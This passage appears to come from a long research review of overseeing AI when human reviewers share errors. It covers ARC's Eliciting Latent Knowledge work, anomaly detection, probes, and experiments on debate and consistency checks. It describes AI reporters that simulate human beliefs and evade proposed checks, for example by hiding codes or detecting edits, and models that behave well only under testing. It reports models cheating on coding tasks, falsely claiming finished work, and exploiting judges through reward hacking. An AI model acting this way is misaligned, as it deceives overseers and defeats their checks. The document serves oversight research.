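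The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training it on scenes that people have labelled could produce either a direct translator, which turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

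Both reporters match the labels wherever people are right, so training on perfect labels could produce either one. But if viewers mislabel 20 scenes out of 10,000, the direct translator contradicts those 20 labels and the human simulator contradicts none, so training favours the simulator. Similarly, a chatbot trained on reviewers' verdicts about wings does better by predicting what the reviewers believe, even if its internal state contains the correct account of lift.

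Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors the more manageable part of the problem. They estimate that if 10,000 labels are enough to train a direct translator, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000, and if it takes a billion labels, the rate must be around one in a billion. They suggest penalising the reporter only when a person is confident that its answer is worse than an alternative. This removes careless labels, but people are often confident in their misconceptions. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a confident label might be wrong, which could work for errors that people abandon once someone explains them. Finally, they suggest rechecking or discarding the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. This would miss a misconception that recurs throughout the data, because no single label reflecting it would have unusual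 influence.

### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC proposes a way of training the reporter, then looks for a conceivable situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. One such situation is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely it is. A counterexample therefore shows that a proposal is not guaranteed to work, though the proposal might still work in practice.

Some remedies are meant to produce better labels. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and a viewer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. The operator's labels would penalize a reporter that simulates this viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks all 100. The second reporter would still miss tampering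 based on physics that nobody knows.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics before they label the scenes. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate or a similar method makes the assistants honest. They object that explaining the knowledge to people might take far more resources than training it into the predictor. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person the developers have the resources to produce. A more speculative remedy is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then people could not use it to label the scenes.

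Other remedies keep the labels and add a penalty during training that should favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so developers could penalise long or slow reporters. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the translator's task grows as the predictor gets larger. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the translator has to recognise a diamond from its atoms, and for a large enough predictor the simulator incurs the smaller penalty.

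Developers could also penalise a reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, whereas the translator only needs to know where the diamond is. This can fail if a thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out, since what people will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond. Another proposal penalises reporters that work with many predictors, because a simulator works with almost any predictor that produces the same video, while a translator works with only one. A simulator can avoid this penalty by checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise.

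Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about comparing a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose a harmless-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people would put it at 1%. The diamond has a 1% chance of being safe. The video shows a safe diamond in about half of these scenes, and a human simulator attributes each of those videos to either tampering or a successful defence. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of all scenes, a successful defence in about 25%, and almost never both. Two unrelated events this common would coincide in about 6% of scenes, so the missing overlap could reveal that the reporter is a human simulator. A more elaborate simulator might adjust its answers to restore the overlap and still need less computation than the translator, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this possibility far from watertight.

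In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that differ between scenes with identical video | The reporter varies its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides a code in answers that people cannot check |
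| Require similar internal states to give similar answers | A small internal change, such as adding "not" to a stored sentence, can reverse the facts |
| Let the reporter read only a few internal values | It may take fewer values to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compression may itself rely on simulating people's conclusions |
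| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check the consequences | The reporter detects the edit and simulates what people would expect to follow |
| Improve the predictor and reporter together in small steps | The predictor starts using a new way of predicting, for which a human simulator is cheaper |
| Keep only reporters that agree with each other | Human simulators can agree with each other too |
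| Extrapolate from increasingly careful judges | The reporter simulates a slightly more careful judge, who can still be fooled |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Honest reporting in a simulation may not carry over to the real world |

### ARC's work up to 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* then proposed a way to detect when a model produces a normal-looking result in an abnormal way. Developers would first find out why the model predicts that a diamond will appear in trusted scenes without tampering, then check whether the same explanation applies to each new scene. A false picture could trigger an alarm even if it looked perfect to people.

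If a misconception already affects the trusted examples, the detector treats the mistake as normal and will not flag it when it is repeated. Researchers have tested detectors of this type on "quirky" models, which are trained to answer accurately when a prompt starts with "Alice" and to use a consistent but unreliable method when it starts with "Bob" (EleutherAI, *MAD research update*). The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) learn what is normal from easy, correctly labelled examples.

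By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly put this idea aside. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now hopes to analyse the model itself to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. Showing by testing alone that this rate is below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, and a model that behaves well only during tests would still pass. ARC's "mechanistic" estimators are not allowed to assume that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour.

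The researcher illustrates the difference with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to +20. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar and estimates an average of 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores have no pattern and average zero. The 1,000 checked numbers then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If the scores do have a pattern, the estimator needs an explanation of it as an additional input.

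ARC conjectures that, for any type of network with random weights, some mechanistic estimator is on average at least as accurate as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type, the multilayer perceptron. But training gives a network a great deal of structure, and ARC does not yet have a general way to find that structure and represent it in a form the estimator can use.

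In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. ARC's plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he or she considers less likely than not.

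Even if ARC's plan succeeded, people would still have to choose the mathematically defined function it uses to score a model's outputs or their effects on the world. The *Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. If the function measured human approval, even a perfect estimate would only show how often people would approve, including when they are all mistaken.

### Measurements, proofs and probes

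A measurement can reveal a shared error because its result can depend on the truth even when the reviewers' verdicts do not. Suppose a wind-tunnel test releases puffs of smoke in front of a wing. Since some tests are botched, the upper puff reaches the back edge first with probability 95% if the schoolbook account of lift is false, and 5% if it is true. If the upper puff arrives first in a single test, even odds become 19 to 1 against the schoolbook account, whereas a thousand reviews left the odds unchanged in the two-worlds example.

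Someone still has to choose the instrument. Scales that measure the upward force on the wing give the same reading whichever explanation of lift is right, so taking more readings wouldn't settle the question. A company whose staff all believe the schoolbook account may see no reason to test it with smoke. Repeating a measurement also doesn't help if the instrument is badly calibrated, because every reading contains the same error.

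Measurements become less reliable when an AI system has a reason to tamper with them. Developers can respond to each new form of tampering by adding or strengthening sensors, but the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that this approach can work for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous steps and a fixed set of axioms. If the checker works correctly, a proof that passes establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Suppose a company wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "every item in the output is at least as large as the one before it". A program that always returns an empty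 list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If all the reviewers overlook this, they will not discover the omission from the proof.

Computer-checked proofs leave much less room for shared error, because people need to check only a short statement and its definitions instead of thousands of lines of argument. For claims about the physical world, people must also check the assumptions. For example, a theorem that assumes air has no friction can't be relied on for a real wing if friction matters.

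A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. If the network represents a statement by a list of numbers h, a linear probe calculates w · h + b and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive. Developers fit the weights w and the constant b to a set of labelled statements. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the network's activity contains information that predicts the labels.

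The labels determine what the probe detects. If they include people's mistakes, a probe for what people believe fits them better than a probe for truth, just as the human simulator fits better than the direct translator. Gold labels can distinguish the two probes. Given 300 statements that everyone once wrongly believed, a perfect probe for truth would label them all false, while a perfect probe for those people's beliefs would label them all true. But the developers can include only misconceptions that someone has already exposed, and a probe for what today's experts believe would also pass this test. The probe can also detect only what the network has learned. If every text in the training data repeats the schoolbook account of lift, the network may not contain a correct one.

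### Safety research without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues argue that research into whether AI systems are safe is especially exposed to shared errors. In their example, a company's AI agents help estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The company cannot safely give the new agent chances to cause serious harm and count how often it takes them, so it has to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on models trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how much these results reveal about the new agent, and no gold tasks exist for that judgment.

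The company must also combine results that depend on each other. Suppose ten papers each report a finding that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is not. If the papers were independent, they would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the findings are just as likely for an unsafe agent as for a safe one. The combined evidence then multiplies the odds by only 1/(0.9/1,024 + 0.1), or about 9.9, when the chance of error is included. More papers that use the same theory could never raise this above 10.

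The overall conclusion can be far too confident even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI agents than for human researchers, because the agents share weights and training data and can produce many more papers. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't solve the problem, because existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilities that depend on each other.

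In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this, because a company may discover that its safety estimate was too optimistic only after deploying a dangerous system. Researchers can safely test their methods on weaker models, but the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

This argument is about future research and has limited direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These results show that models can present failed work as successful, but not how many errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

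### The hope that training on checkable tasks generalises

A more optimistic view is that models trained on a wide enough range of tasks with checkable answers will also become accurate on questions that nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues think the simplest version of this is plausible. The predictor already needs an accurate picture of the vault to forecast the video, so the reporter may most naturally answer easy questions by translating that picture into words, and it might then answer hard ones the same way.

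Supporters can also point out that models already write well, although writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing reliably even if they cannot define what makes it good. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong.

Their own example is an agent that must design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers cannot grade this reliably, so they train it on an easier task, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. For this to work, they would have to show three things:

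- Agents that do well on the easier task also do well on the real one.
- This remains true when the agents move from training to real use.
- The agents' performance does not fall when they make that move.

Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the move to real use, because developers can continue training after deployment. The link between the two tasks is harder to establish, because nobody can reliably measure performance on the real task. If the existing honesty tests are flawed, an agent can learn to predict their results perfectly without learning to detect dishonesty.

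Past errors offer a partial test of whether a model can detect mistakes that all its reviewers share. Developers could train the model on checkable questions that people answer correctly, then give it 300 questions that every reviewer gets wrong but that a measurement or proof has since settled. The corrections would have to be missing from its training data, which is a reason to use recent discoveries. If the model answered all 300 correctly, its error rate on questions of this kind would probably be below 1%, and it would clearly not be imitating the reviewers. But a measurement or proof has already exposed all of these errors, and the model might do worse on errors that remain hidden.

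To extend the result to hidden errors, developers would need to understand why a model generalises as it does. *Returning to ARC* describes attempts to influence generalisation as promising but closely correlated. They will all fail together if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the training details. The director puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

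## Experiments on debate with mistaken human judges

Experimenters must know the right answer to tell whether a debate corrected its judges. These experiments therefore use errors that the participants make but other people have already discovered. If everyone still believed the mistaken schoolbook explanation of how wings produce lift, no researcher could count how many judges a debate had corrected.

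In most trials, researchers also use the answer key to assign one AI system to the true answer and another to a false one, so one system always argues for the truth. That system usually has good evidence, because its training data contain the correction. If everyone shares an error, both systems may have learned it from the same texts, in which case neither would dispute it. These trials test whether people accept a correction once someone offers it, which is only part of what debate would have to achieve.

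### Judges who had not read the story

The early trials tested judges who lacked information rather than judges who held mistaken beliefs. Judges answered questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Carro and colleagues summarise the results. Very short debates, tested in 2022, did not help. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

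Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants, and that their accuracy fell because the consultants were wrong half the time.

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that the debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passage. People who have never read a story have no firm beliefs about it, so these trials are weak evidence that debate can correct a misconception.

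### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. The judges gave a first answer, spent three rounds questioning either two debaters or one consultant, then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite published sources.

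Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The conference version by Rahman and colleagues adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

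These averages hide where the advantage came from. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right afterwards | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right at first, wrong afterwards | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate corrected no larger a share of judges' mistakes than consultancy did, but it did better overall because it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. Consultants who happened to be defending the truth against a mistaken judge succeeded in 62 of 83 sessions, while those who attacked a right answer succeeded in 71 of 140. Debate protected judges from dishonest advisers, but it also made honest advisers less effective.

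Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. When judges were initially at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, debate changed the answer in 33% of cases and consultancy in 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors that everyone shares are likely to be held confidently, since people rarely doubt what everyone around them believes.

The sceptics were also only slightly less accurate than the mainstream judges at the start of the debate sessions (62.0% compared with 64.2%), so a person's general view of COVID-19 only weakly predicted whether they would get a particular claim wrong. The trial shows that debate can help people with strong opinions, but it did not test debate on a group of judges who shared a misconception.

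### Judges who started from a false belief

Carro and colleagues came closer to doing so. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. They then wrote specific questions that someone with the false belief would tend to get wrong. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably assume that American policy in the 1970s dealt with research into such aircraft, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the 507 participants started with the false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

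Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in the consultancy group did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), although people in that group became more confident.

The rise is statistically significant, but the groups were small. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did after the debate, so the final percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way and might be no better than guessing. The debate group also began about ten points lower than the consultancy group. If unlucky guesses lowered its first score, part of the improvement would have happened without a debate. The debate group's final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

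A correction is more valuable if it carries over to related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another group read a debate on one question, then answer a different one on the same topic. After reading about American policy, for instance, people might say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. This is only weak evidence that debate changed the underlying belief. The group had started at 50.6% on its own questions, and its final score was not significantly above chance. The true difference between the two debate groups could be 13 points or more in either direction.

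Judges who were confident after a debate were right somewhat more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone with those who later discussed the debate in groups, and found that 61% were right. Among those who said they were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. A developer who used only these confident verdicts would have to discard almost three-quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

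### Rhetoric that works for either side

The debaters in these trials had no instructions to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested debates in which one side did exploit them. They generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the original story had been most inclined to suspect. In some versions, one side's speeches used rhetoric aimed at one of four known biases in human judgment. The facts of the story stayed the same, and the side using this rhetoric was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

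Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story. Their judgments shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the rhetoric (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, so the experiment does not show which biases matter. Liu and colleagues had tested the manipulated debates on six AI models and kept only those that swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Rhetoric that was not selected this way could have a smaller effect. A debater trained against human judges might have a larger one, because training would select for whatever worked on people.

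When asked after giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used the rhetoric. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but people may also be more likely to call a speech manipulative after rejecting its conclusion.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a large effect of speaking order. However, each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so each order was tested on a different pair of stories, which may have differed in difficulty. Overall, judges were right only about half the time. Those who explained their verdict with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but nobody has tested whether telling judges to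 look for such evidence would help.

### An adviser who is usually right

Consultants in debate trials are wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes them scores 50%. Real AI systems are right much more often, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation by telling participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. The model's answers were right on 75% of the questions, so a participant could score 75% by accepting all of them.

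In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four hard questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall.

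Reading both sides seemed to help people be right more often when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. The same people moved less towards the model's answer in general, which made their stated probabilities less accurate because the model was usually right.

Each participant faced one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model simply switched to the right answer. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's replies. These 40 are real successes at oversight, but looking for contradictions would not expose a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

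The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

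Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. They may have treated each accurate detail they found as support for the conclusion. In the second wave of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this misplaced confidence.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. A sample of ten is only suggestive, but the wider spread is consistent with an AI answer pulling everyone towards the same conclusion. A company that shows its reviewers a model's answer before they judge it may be introducing an error that they all share.

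Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a result from *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). In that study, people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone, which suggested that people could spot a chatbot's mistakes by questioning it. But on the questions that tested factual knowledge, participants sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5), and the gap was larger in a replication.

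Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the chatbot doesn't, and it cannot correct a mistake both make. The message counts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. In the reading-comprehension part of the data, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, so the explanation does not cover all of Bowman's results.

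### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues got the highest accuracy in their human experiments by combining individual participants' answers into group votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The percentages correspond to 72 groups, so weighting by confidence led to only two more correct groups after the debate.

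Much of the gain follows from the jury theorem. The debates had raised the average participant's accuracy from slightly under 50% to about 61%. Three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time produce a correct majority 66% of the time. The groups could also draw on people who had never held the false belief, and a panel whose members all share an error has no such people.

Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Among members of the groups that held one, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% were right after it. Adding two AI systems to the discussion, one arguing for each answer, raised human accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this difference could be due to chance.

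### AI judges with implanted beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges false beliefs by telling them to answer as someone who held those beliefs would. The table shows how often the misled judges were right.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 3.5% | 20.2% |

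Debate made two of these judges worse, and even the best result left four in five verdicts wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with a consultant than with a debate. This may be because a judge looking for a reason to keep its belief can find one in every debate, where one side always defends that belief, but in only half of the consultancies. This could also explain why Rahman's human judges corrected no more mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy.

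The implanted beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have been following the first instruction. Results were also mixed for models without an implanted belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

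Discussion among copies of one model tended to make them conform. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% on panels that started with a correct majority. In panels free to disagree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

Seven judges drawn from five models, each given its own invented personal background, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The experiment does not show whether the different models or the different backgrounds were responsible.

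### Why the results differ

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they hold. This fits the early success with hidden stories. It may also explain why AI judges without implanted beliefs gained little, since most of them already knew the answers. But hidden information is not enough to make debate helpful. The people in the detective experiment had not read the stories either, but the facts they learned from the debaters could support either suspect.

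The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro's AI judges show a similar pattern, but her human judges, who were presumably much weaker than the debaters on these topics, benefited from debate. No trial with human judges has varied only this gap.

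A third difference is whether one debater must defend the correct answer. Elasky and Nakasako let AI debaters choose their own positions on coding and reasoning tasks, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the AI judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so. This setting is closer to a real shared error than one in which the experimenter assigns a debater the correct answer.

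### Debate as a source of training rewards

If a judge approves wrong answers during training, the model is rewarded for them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model acted as the critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was not assigned a side, and the judge could see the whole problem.

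In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate than consultancy did. The judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

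A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange, so most of the benefit came from having another opinion to check. But critics can raise only the objections they can find. In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same family of models, so the critic may miss the same errors as the judge, a possibility raised in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge* on the forum LessWrong. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the improved verdicts.

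Carro and colleagues describe Kenton and colleagues' *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers intended. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. AI judges gave the rewards in both experiments, so neither shows what debaters would learn from human judges who all hold the same false belief.

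## Experiments with consistency checks

A reviewer who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still notice that it contradicts another answer. Consistency checks miss false answers that are consistent with each other, so their usefulness depends on how often real mistakes conflict with something else the judge or model accepts.

### Chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed the method for AI models that are stronger than the people evaluating them. People supply a rule that relates the right answers to each other, such as "these two chess positions are equally good for White", then look for answers that break it. They can do this without knowing the right answers. The size of a violation sets a minimum on the error. If a chess program's estimates of a player's winning chances differ by 69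 percentage points between two equivalent positions, at least one is off by 34.5 points or more.

Fluri and colleagues checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. They rotated and reflected boards without pawns, which should not change who is winning. They also swapped the two players' positions, and compared Leela's evaluations before and after the only legal move. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Its ratings of the same pawnless board in different orientations differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of 200,000 cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

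Such failures became rarer when Leela searched further ahead, but eight times as much search cut them by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

The same approach exposed contradictions in language models. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, GPT-4 still failed 58.8% of the time. Telling it to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the failures on opposites to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In 78 of 1,560 cases in a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was worse.

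The chess results show that people can catch mistakes they could never have found by judging one position at a time. But these were Leela's mistakes, and nothing suggests that human players shared them. If Leela misjudged a position the same way in every orientation, rotating the board would not expose the error. People also have to get the rules right. Reviewers who believe that the air above and below a wing must meet at the back edge could write that down as a rule, and the check would flag the correct account of lift as an error.

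### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Forecasts let researchers compare consistency with accuracy, because events eventually settle the questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could be sure of making against a model's forecasts under the logarithmic market scoring rule. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader who moves both forecasts to 50% gains log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, on the losing party and loses log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, on the winning one. The profit is 0.041 whoever wins. For a probability p that something happens and q that it doesn't, the guaranteed profit is

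−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This profit is zero when p and q add up to one. For sums that miss 100% by the same amount, it is larger when the forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to forecasters built on eight language models. The less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Across forecasters, the correlation between guaranteed profit and later forecasting error was 0.62 for questions from prediction websites and 0.49 for questions generated from news articles. The correlations were higher for a check on conditional probabilities (0.92 and 0.71) and lower for the check on opposites (0.60 and −0.36).

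Part of this correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with their forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency outperformed the exam by a wider margin than the first, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But even if inconsistency correlated perfectly with forecasting error, it could only be used to rank forecasters. A misconception that made them all equally less accurate would not change the ranking.

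Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced each probability with the one the trader's bets would produce. It became more consistent on the checks they had used to correct it, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. They also point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks.

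Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of related questions, then trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers after reading the reasoning behind each one.

| Method | Change in squared error | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciliation | −9.3% | 82–90% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | 42–53% |
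| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | 100% |
| Reconciliation by an untrained model | +4.0% | 100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some. Yuan and colleagues had also trained the successful model on the outcomes of past questions, so its improvement did not come from consistency alone. When they withheld the reasoning, the reduction in error shrank to 2.7%.

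Simple checks also find fewer mistakes as models improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two basic tests of forecasting consistency, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the most capable models give incompatible answers much less often. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), however, training a small model to forecast reduced the guaranteed profit on Paleka's checks by 15% overall but made the model worse on the check for opposites.

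### Searching for truth inside a model

Consistency can also guide a search through a model's internal activity. A model trained on human labels may learn errors that human raters can't detect. To avoid this, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS looks for a feature that is consistent in the way truth should be, without using human labels.

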